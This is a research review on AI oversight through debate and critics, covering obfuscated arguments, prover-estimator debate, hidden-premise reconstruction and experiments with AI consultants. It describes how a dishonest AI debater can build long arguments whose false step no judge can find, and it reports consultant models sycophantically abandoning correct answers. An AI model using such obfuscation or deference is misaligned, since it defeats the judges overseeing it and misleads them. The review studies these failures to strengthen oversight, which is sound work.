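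Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants could have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research was of some use. But many treated the lack of a contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

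Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That may be right, but some rise is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the probability that the answer is right should rise to

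0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80) ≈ 79%.

If research would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding no flaw should raise the probability that an answer is right to about 94%. People go wrong when they overestimate their chances of finding a flaw.

The experiment also didn't test a critic that identifies exactly which statement is false. The research questions suggested where to look, but participants had to find the flaw themselves in unfamiliar subjects. A specific objection might have worked better. The same team had earlier shown people a short argument for each answer while they consulted GPT-3.5. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only consulted the model and 75% for the model alone.

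### A false step that neither side can find

In most of these studies, somebody knew where the flaw was, because a person had planted it or an expert had described it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case, from experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who weren't experts. The debaters broke their answers into smaller claims, and each round moved on to one disputed claim. A debater with a wrong answer could often give a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

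Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and concludes that it has none at all. At least one of those two claims must be false, but identifying a false one would reveal something about the factors, and finding them is far harder than showing that they exist. If the debate moves on to one of the two ranges, the dishonest debater can split it again.

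The honest debater has an independent argument for the opposite conclusion, so it can make a rebutting attack. The dishonest debater can reply that this argument must also contain a mistake, even though the debater can't say where. In this example, the judge might see that a proof about a primality test is easier to check than a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano thought such a difference was much harder to see in their physics debates.

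They also describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is equally hard to settle. After eight rounds there are 256 small claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

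Suppose that an argument has 200 steps and one of them is false, but nobody knows which. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10 ÷ 200 = 5% chance of finding it. If the judge started out thinking that there was a 50% chance of a false step, ten successful checks should lower that only to

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 49%.

To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 190 of the 200.

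Judging how likely each step is to be true doesn't solve the problem. If a conclusion needs 200 independent steps to all be true, and each is 99.5% likely, the conclusion is only 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37% likely, even though a judge would see almost nothing to object to in any one step. To make the conclusion 90% likely, each step would need to be about 99.95% certain, and few human judges could tell 99.5% from 99.95%.

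The probabilities of individual steps also leave out how the steps depend on one another. If exactly one of the 200 steps is false and nobody knows which, each step again has a 99.5% chance of being true, but now the argument is certain to fail.

An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can say only that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the objection alone gives no information about whether the answer is right.

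Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are either short enough that debaters would find any flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. Their evidence is a few worked examples, with no count of how often the tactic succeeded, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the false steps. The problem may also extend beyond physics. McAleese and colleagues note that a real bug can be spread over many lines and hard to pin down, though they didn't study such bugs.

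### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover does the proposer's job. The estimator takes the critic's place, but it never has to say which step is false. It only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
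2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
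5. The prover picks one subclaim as the new current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. The protocol compares the estimator's probability with the judge's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The possible rewards grow each round, so a prover that has told the truth throughout can win back any earlier losses when the estimator's errors are revealed.

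A small case shows why an obfuscated argument stops paying. Suppose that a false claim has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Those statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. It then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

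0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the estimator falsely says that one of them is wrong. The prover can pick any subclaim, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. The estimator therefore loses reward on average only when its vague objection is false, and the judge doesn't have to know whether the objection is true.

With 200 subclaims, the gain in the second case would be only 0.005 per debate, which is hard to detect in training. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its subclaims can have little effect on its conclusion. Specifically, if the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

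They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, where two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, somebody would have to find fatal flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, however many studies there are.

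A chain of 200 steps that all have to be true is far less stable. If one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ = 200. The prover could split the chain in half repeatedly, which gives ρ = 2 at each split but takes eight splits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest prover an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of splits. For this chain that is 1 ÷ 2⁹, or 1 ÷ 512. The guaranteed signal is therefore no stronger than that from checking a single step at random, which would find the false step one time in 200. A proposer defending a patch should therefore offer many overlapping tests instead of one long proof, so that its case can survive the loss of a few tests.

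The condition affects right and wrong answers differently. An estimator can keep a dishonest prover from benefiting even when the argument is unstable, but an honest prover may lose if every argument it can find for a right answer is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. The protocol maintains its hit rate against flawed arguments by allowing false alarms against correct but unstable ones.

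Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to accept honest long arguments while rejecting dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't answer that question. She also said that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step.

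Her comment was about the 2025 definition of stability, which turned out to contain an error that invalidated the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error. The new definition gives a proof of this kind a value of ρ instead of excluding it outright, but the value is so high that her objection still has force.

The protocol has other limits. The two models need similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws so well that the estimator has no evidence of them. The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so a judge can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and nobody could run its procedure for constructing one in practice, because each step needs the true answers.

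### An attempt to train the two models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether ordinary training would produce such an estimator. They trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and labelled claims as true or false. They trained the estimator to minimize the squared difference between its probabilities and those labels. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

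Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one round of training to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble. In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

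Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't translate into behaviour that models can learn through standard training. They call the failure structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but their evidence for that is weak. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't exploit the estimator's mistakes, whatever the rewards are, but a stronger model might be able to split the claim. They also list small models, limited computing power and short debates among the likely causes.

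Guan and Hou acknowledge that their experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. The debates were too short for a false step to be hard to find, and nobody planted one. Larger models could also tell the estimator which subclaims were true, an advantage it would lack in a real case. Guan and Hou don't think their results refute prover-estimator debate. They recommend training the estimator on a fixed set of reliably labelled claims before letting the two models learn together, and trying long arguments with hidden flaws only once that works.

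## Finding the hidden premises of an argument

A critic can quote a false step only if the proposer wrote it down. Suppose a proposer argues, "This patch fixes the bug, because all 40 tests pass." The stated premise may be true, and the flaw may lie in a premise the proposer left out. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme.

*Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan, 2021) repeats a well-known example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Someone took a horse from a stable at night, and the dog there didn't bark enough to wake the two lads in the loft. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor well. His hidden premise is that dogs generally bark when someone comes in, unless they know the person.

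### Why people leave premises out

People usually leave out a premise because their listeners already accept it. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) connects this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give no more information than the conversation requires. For example, a programmer who tells a colleague that the tests pass doesn't need to add that passing tests are evidence that the code works.

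Leaving a doubtful claim unstated can also protect it from challenge. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, some of which hinted that the left would introduce property taxes or open the borders. Voters mostly didn't object to the hints, but they resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright. One explanation is that people who work out an unstated claim for themselves take it for their own idea and believe it more readily.

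Hidden premises are common in model-written code too, because a request rarely specifies every detail. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 code samples written by language models and found two to five unreported design choices per task, and 3.8 on average. In one example, the code used MD5, an outdated hashing method, until the developer saw the assumption and switched to bcrypt. Code that rests on a wrong assumption can still pass its tests, and a model that repairs its code only when a test fails won't then correct the assumption.

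### Reconstructing the patch argument

Reconstructing an argument means working out what else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. For the patch argument, a critic could proceed like this:

1. Find the gap by looking for a case in which the stated premise is true and the conclusion false. All 40 tests could pass and the bug remain if no test triggers the bug.
2. Propose premises that would rule out that case.
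3. Reject any premise that is stronger than the argument needs.
4. Test whether the conclusion now follows. If it doesn't, go back to step 1.

| Candidate premise | Result |
|---|---|
| If all 40 tests pass, the patch fixes the bug | Closes the gap but only restates the inference |
| A program that passes its tests has no bugs | Closes the gap but claims far too much |
| At least one test runs the program under the conditions that triggered the bug | Leaves a gap, because the test might not check the part of the output that was wrong |
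| At least one test would fail if the bug were still there | Closes the gap without claiming much more than it has to |

Even the last candidate isn't quite enough, because the tests might have run on a different version of the program. Once the critic adds the premise that the tests ran on the patched version, it follows that the bug is gone.

Step 3 protects the proposer from a straw man, an attack on something it never claimed. The claim that programs that pass their tests have no bugs is easy to refute, but the proposer doesn't need it. Models make this mistake when they reconstruct arguments. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the premise that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms became the premise that all medicines do.

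The first candidate in the table illustrates a standard objection to this method. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true." For example, "The moon is full, so the patch works" becomes valid once we add "if the moon is full, the patch works." Validity therefore can't show that a reconstruction is right. Attacking the added premise also achieves little, because it amounts to the sufficiency objection that the tests don't prove enough. Pastor and Oostdijk reduce the problem by making annotators identify an argumentation scheme, which limits what the missing premise can be.

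Another check is to suppose that the premise is false and ask whether the conclusion needs another look. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) applies a version of this test to design decisions. It counts an earlier decision as a premise of a later one if reversing the earlier decision would force a review of the later one.

The four steps don't lead to a unique answer. "The tests cover every input that the program accepts" might also close the gap. The proposer may have had that premise in mind, or no particular premise. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an argument can have several faithful reconstructions. Pastor and Oostdijk report that when annotators in an earlier project wrote out missing premises in their own words, only 32% of the words overlapped.

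A critic can always name another hidden premise, whether the answer is right or wrong. The patch argument also assumes that the test runner reports failures correctly, that the program behaves the same way on users' computers, and that the bug existed before the patch. Each of these rests on further assumptions about logs, computers and bug reports.

### Which hidden premise to attack

A hidden premise is worth attacking if the conclusion depends on it, there is real reason to doubt it, and the judge can check it. The table shows how these conditions apply to the patch argument.

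| Hidden premise | Conclusion depends on it? | Doubtful? | Judge can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one test would fail if the bug were still there | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the tests on the old version |
| The tests ran on the patched version | Yes | Slightly | Yes, from the log |
| The computer's processor works correctly | Yes | Hardly | With difficulty |
| The user described the crash accurately | Yes | Perhaps | Only by asking the user |
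| The tests cover every line of the program | No | Yes | Yes |

The premise in the first row is the best target because a simple check can settle it. If all 40 tests also pass on the old, buggy version, none of them detects the bug, so passing on the patched version is no evidence of a fix. If one test fails on the old version because of the bug and passes on the patched version, the proposer's argument becomes much stronger.

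As with critical questions, the judge learns little from hearing the assumption named unless the critic has evidence against it or the proposer gets a turn to defend it.

### Premise or licence to infer?

Philosophers disagree about whether the link between premises and conclusion is itself a premise. Some hold that it is, so every undercutting attack denies a premise the arguer left unstated. Stephen Toulmin instead called the link a warrant and regarded it as a licence to infer the conclusion from the premises. Pollock's undercutting defeaters fit Toulmin's view, since they target that link.

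Treating the link as a premise is useful because it puts everything the argument relies on in one list, and a computer can then check whether the conclusion follows. But if every link has to be a premise, the result is a regress. Suppose we add "if all 40 tests pass, the patch works" to the patch argument. Someone could then ask what entitles us to combine that sentence with the test results, and we would have to add another premise, which would raise the same question. At some point the arguer has to draw a conclusion without adding a premise that permits it.

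Saying that undercutting attacks deny the added conditional also creates a problem. In elementary logic, "if all 40 tests pass, the patch works" is false only when the tests pass and the patch doesn't work. To show that it is false, a critic would have to show that the patch is broken, which is a rebutting attack. The discovery that the coding model generated the tests from the patch only removes a reason to believe the conditional.

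Defenders of the premise view can reply that the hidden premise is more specific, such as "the tests are independent of the patch." The discovery does contradict that premise. But independent tests can still miss a bug, so the step from the longer list of premises to the conclusion remains defeasible. Both views seem partly right, and we can often translate an objection from one into the other.

The choice matters for anyone labelling objections to train a critic. One annotator may treat the independence of the tests as a hidden premise and label the objection undermining, while another treats it as a condition on the inference and labels it undercutting. They agree about the flaw, but counts of how often each kind of attack succeeds would depend on who did the labelling. In ASPIC+ the label can also change the outcome, since undercutting attacks succeed without being weighed against the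 argument they attack.

Pastor and Oostdijk offer a sensible compromise. They write the link as a conditional to check the argument for completeness, but keep such conditionals separate from missing facts. One of their examples is a tweet that relies on the word of Deborah Birx, a former White House official, to argue that nobody had proved the COVID-19 vaccine would prevent infection. The missing fact is that Birx was in a position to know. The conditional is that if she was in a position to know and made this claim, the claim is true. Objecting that she had no access to the data would challenge the missing fact, while objecting that she had a motive to mislead would challenge the link.

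In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) label both rebuttals and undercuts as "contradiction," although the annotators of the short texts they use had distinguished the two. A critic's training data should keep them apart, because a critic that learned from the merged labels could treat evidence that a patch's tests are badly designed as evidence that the patch is broken. It would be safer for annotators to record the exact proposition an objection denies, whether the proposer stated it, and whether the objection gives any reason to think the conclusion false. Researchers could then assign labels under either theory.

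### Early scores and word cues

In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues released the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a set of 1,970 multiple-choice questions about hidden premises. Each question has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate premises, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that comment sections have not failed, and the reason is that the writer enjoys reading them. The incorrect premise is that comments always distract the writer from work. The correct one is that they are a welcome distraction from work, though adding it still leaves a large gap between the reason and the claim.

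The language model BERT scored as high as 77% on these questions, only three points below the average for people with no training in the task. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that the model was relying on word cues such as "not", which appeared more often in correct premises than in incorrect ones. They added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which made the other premise correct and balanced the cues. BERT's accuracy then fell to about the level of guessing.

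Newer models do better on the original task. Ryu and colleagues report accuracies of 70–72% for two small Qwen models with no special training, and up to 92.6% for a model trained on the task. The trained model may have learned the same word cues, so its score isn't strong evidence that it can find hidden premises.

### Checking generated premises in logic

A critic usually has to come up with the missing premise instead of choosing between two candidates. In 2021, Chakrabarty and colleagues had BART, an early language model, generate missing premises. People judged between 38% and 66% of them plausible, depending on the dataset and how the model was trained.

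Plausibility is a weak test, and *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), an earlier paper by Feng and Hunter, adds a logical test. DeepSeek V3.2 received a reason and a claim and wrote one to three steps connecting them. Other programs translated the sentences into logical formulas, treated similar phrases as equivalent, and checked whether the claim followed. The table shows how often the claim followed on 250 items from Habernal and colleagues' task.

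| Hidden premises added | Claim follows |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| The correct premise from the dataset | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 56.0% |

The human-written premises made almost no difference, so either they are poor premises or the translation into logic loses much of their meaning. The generated steps may have done better partly because the model had seen the claim and could lead up to it in similar words. Even when a chain of steps makes a claim follow, the steps may be false or not what the speaker meant.

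Feng and Hunter's later paper shows how far a model's chain of premises can stray from the original argument. To connect the smell of landfills to the claim that they are a bad way to handle rubbish, the model wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, and so on. But someone could object to landfills just because they smell. Disproving the point about decomposition would then refute a premise the model invented, without affecting that person's objection.

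In that paper, adding premises raised the accuracy of a three-way classification of sentence pairs from 42.6% to 55.5%. But the prompt specified whether each claim followed from the reason or contradicted it, and pairs with no relation got no premises. Some of the gain may therefore come from the answers in the prompts.

### How people and models do on real texts

People find the task hard too. For Pastor and Oostdijk's corpus, at least three annotators independently read each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 or immigration and looked for a hidden premise or conclusion that expressed a position on the topic. Most annotators found it excruciating to do this for more than two hours a day. In the final labels, 30% of the tweets had a hidden premise, 4% had a hidden conclusion and 66% had neither.

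Annotators agreed moderately on whether anything was missing, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement varied a lot depending on who the annotators were. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, and some from readers filling the gap in different ways. The best of four small classifiers found 71% of the enthymemes in a test set of 149 tweets, and 54% of the tweets it flagged were enthymemes. Its training data recorded how divided the annotators were, which seems to have helped, although the training method also differed in other ways.

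Sandulu and colleagues gave newer models a more concrete task. Software teams often keep short records of their design decisions, and a decision may depend on an earlier one that its record doesn't mention. For example, one record from a British government publishing system says that the program will save every revision of a document in its own database, but doesn't mention the earlier decision to have a local database. The models read one record with its references to other records masked, and picked its premises from a list of about 25 earlier decisions.

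| System | Stated premises found | Hidden premises found | Share of its picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, no language model | 57% | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 93% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3, with reasoning | 86% | 90% | 74% |

These are good results, and word overlap clearly can't explain them. But choosing from a list of candidates is much easier than thinking of a premise unaided, and there were only 16 hidden premises. Two Claude models had labelled them, and four of the 16 lost that label when the researchers removed one example from the labelling instructions and ran the models again. Reasoning also made Qwen pick more decisions. When the word-overlap method made as many picks, its gain on hidden premises was about 69% of Qwen's gain from reasoning.

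### Training models to reconstruct arguments

Ryu and colleagues tested whether practice reconstructing arguments makes models better at related tasks. They built a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes out an argument's premises and conclusion and translates them into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The solver also removes premises that no proof uses. A model then judges whether the reconstruction represents the premises accurately and includes everything necessary and nothing else. If the reconstruction fails, the system tries again. Arguments with formal fallacies skip the validity check, since an accurate reconstruction of an invalid argument has to be invalid.

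The system reconstructed 3,175 arguments, which had about eight premises each on average. About 41% of the premises were hidden. The share was 47–52% in the debate handbooks and 36–38% in the arguments written by models.

The table shows results on seven tasks for two of the models. The 8B model was trained either on each task alone or on reconstruction first and then the task. The 4B model, which was already instruction-tuned, was trained on reconstruction but not on the tasks. Scores are percentages, some for accuracy and others for macro-F1.

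| Task | 8B, task only | 8B, reconstruction first | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (Webis) | 35.0 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 36.4 |
| Argument quality (UKP) | 92.5 | 92.9 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Argument quality (CMV) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| Whether a conclusion is new | 53.1 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 53.6 |
| Choosing the hidden premise | 91.7 | 92.6 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| Whether a legal argument is correct | 54.7 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
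| Logical reading comprehension | 84.5 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The 8B model improved on all seven tasks, though some of the gains were tiny. The 4B model got worse at judging legal arguments, the task on which the 8B model gained most. Some of the benefit may come from reading the arguments rather than from learning to reconstruct them. Another 4B model scored 74.1% on reading comprehension after training on that task alone, 78.3% when it first trained on the argument texts, and 79.0% when it first learned to reconstruct the arguments.

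Training on fallacious arguments lowered the average score, so Ryu and colleagues left them out. They attribute the drop to the test tasks, which contain few fallacies. An AI critic would encounter many more, so it might need that training.

### Noticing a false premise without a prompt

A critic that finds a hidden premise must also notice if it is false. Several benchmarks test whether models notice false premises, though usually in questions rather than arguments. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into mathematics problems. In one problem, they gave the share of a library's books that are in German as 10% and later as 20%. The table shows how often some of the 15 models pointed out the error, with and without an instruction to check the premises.

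| Model | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

A critic's job is to look for errors, so the right column is probably the better guide to how these models would do as critics. The left column may be more relevant to judges and proposers, who could easily accept a false premise because nobody asked about it. Both columns cover only flawed problems, so they can't show how often a model told to look for an error would invent one. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) found that models also struggled with questions whose false premise becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning.

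All those models are from 2025 or earlier. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, has published results for newer ones on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they get without checking whether it makes sense. The newest models may do better. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and the benchmark has no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

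*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small on-device model on 150 valid questions and 110 with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model made up an answer to 69% of the false-premise questions, compared with about 26% for a small Gemma model and 13% for a small Llama. That gives it a hit rate of 31%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of valid questions it refused to answer, was only 0.7%. It therefore missed most false premises, but an objection from it was strong evidence that something was wrong with the question.

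## Does targeting hidden premises make judges more accurate?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether targeting hidden premises makes judges more accurate. A direct test would vary only whether an AI critic targets hidden premises and measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. The nearest AI evidence comes from models that look for the source of their own disagreement. There are also older experiments in which people challenged each other's assumptions.

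### The case for attacking them

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to check a premise it depends on. If the proposer leaves that premise unstated, perhaps because it is the weakest part of the argument, the judge may never think of it unless a critic brings it up.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The task is to choose which of five numbers is the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o argued for 6, saying that 3 + 3 = 6 is a useful step towards 24. Its hidden premise, that 6, 7 and 7 can be combined to make 24, is false. The opposing debater, Claude Sonnet 4, pointed out that GPT-4o had never shown how to get from 6 to 24, and gave a complete solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, which makes 3/7 the correct choice. The judge,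 GPT-4o-mini, had picked 6 when answering alone but chose 3/7 after the debate.

A judge can see that a calculation is missing without being able to solve the puzzle. But Claude also supplied a solution that the judge could verify, and that solution may have changed the judge's verdict.

Exposing a premise may also make a judge less willing to accept it. In the Italian campaign study, stating the hints outright made voters less willing to accept them.

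### The case against

Arguments for right answers can have hidden premises too. Claude's argument for 3/7 assumed, correctly but without showing it, that no other solution to the puzzle goes through 4, 6, 10 or 14. In another version of the exchange, where the two models argued independently, the judge remarked that there might be other intermediate steps. It still picked the right answer, but a critic who pressed the point might have persuaded it otherwise.

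Since a critic can always find something unstated, the value of the attack depends on whether the premise is false and whether the judge can tell. Suppose that the critic names one hidden premise for every answer, and the judge rejects the answer if it concludes that the premise is false. Let f be the share of wrong answers for which the premise really is false, and g the share of right answers for which it is false. (A right answer can have a bad argument behind it.) If the judge's check is correct with probability c, then

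hit rate − false-alarm rate = (f − g) × (2c − 1).

With invented figures of f = 50%, g = 10% and c = 90%, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 18%. If c drops to 60%, the hit rate stays at 50%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 42%. A researcher who tested the critic only on wrong answers would see no difference between the two judges.

Attacking a hidden premise therefore helps most when the judge is good at checking that premise, and weak judges may not be. The judge also has to actually check it, and Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether judges do so before anyone relies on a critic. A judge who simply trusts the critic will treat every unstated premise as a flaw.

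### Models that look for the crux

Jiang and colleagues' main experiment tested a procedure they call disagreement resolution. They took the idea from human mediation and from Double Crux, a technique in which two people look for the point on which their disagreement turns. Two models, which they call consultants, answer a question independently. The experiment used only questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Then:

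1. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every conflict between the two arguments and decides who has the stronger case on each.
3. It either keeps its answer or adopts the other consultant's, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. The consultants repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

The crux in this procedure may be a disputed premise, an inference step or a subquestion. The consultants' instructions list unstated assumptions as just one example of a conflict, alongside differences over numbers and concepts. Jiang and colleagues don't break down the results by kind of conflict, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of finding a hidden premise.

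They compared the procedure with a debate in which each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In a third condition, the consultants wrote five rounds of argument without seeing each other's work. The 620 questions came from three collections of very hard multiple-choice problems: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which got only 19.6% right on average without help.

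The judges scored 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with two independent consultants and 49.2% with debate. Since one of the two consultants was always right, a judge who flipped a coin between them would have scored 50%. Debate helped narrow the options to two, but on average it didn't help these judges choose between them.

The table averages the two judges' scores. The last column is the score a judge would have got by always accepting the first answer of whichever consultant was right more often.

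| Consultants and questions | Debate | Independent consultants | Disagreement resolution | Better consultant's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 57% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, SuperGPQA | 60% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 40% | 57% | 38% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 58% | 56% | 76% | 65% |
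| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, SuperGPQA | 44% | 55% | 66% | 68% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Overall | 49% | 57% | 62% | 65% |

So the judges would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and trusting the better consultant, though they might not have known which one that was. Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they removed questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time. Averaged over all conditions, disagreement resolution then scored about 59% and debate about 42%. Trusting one consultant would have scored about 50%, so disagreement resolution tended to move the consultants towards the truth.

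Debate beat disagreement resolution in two of the main experiment's 12 combinations of consultants, judge and questions, both with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants. As judges, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.3% with debate and 64.7% with disagreement resolution on SuperGPQA, and Gemma scored 44.3% and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. Either difference could be due to chance. When Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by around 3 points with the stronger ones. They suggest that a strong judge can learn from a conflict that would only confuse a weak one.

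### Who did the checking?

Consultants reached a consensus on more than 99% of questions in the GPT-4o and Claude pairing and 96% in the other. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the consensus in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy scores imply that more than 200 of those agreed answers were wrong, so it rejected less than 1% of the wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues' own formula makes the same point. Leaving out some small corrections, it is

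judge's accuracy ≈ P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(consultants still disagree and the judge picks the right answer).

If consultants almost always agree, the second term is close to zero and the judge hardly matters, so any benefit from looking for the crux must have come from its effect on the consultants. The experiment is good evidence that two capable models can sometimes correct each other, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a weak judge can use an exposed premise to catch a mistake.

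The consultants may also have reached some of their agreement without carefully examining a crux. GPT-4o switched to the other consultant's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, often abandoning the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right 64% of the time before talking to GPT-4o, but the judges were right only 38% of the time afterwards. The judges nearly always accepted the consensus, so the discussions must have replaced many of Claude's right answers with wrong ones.

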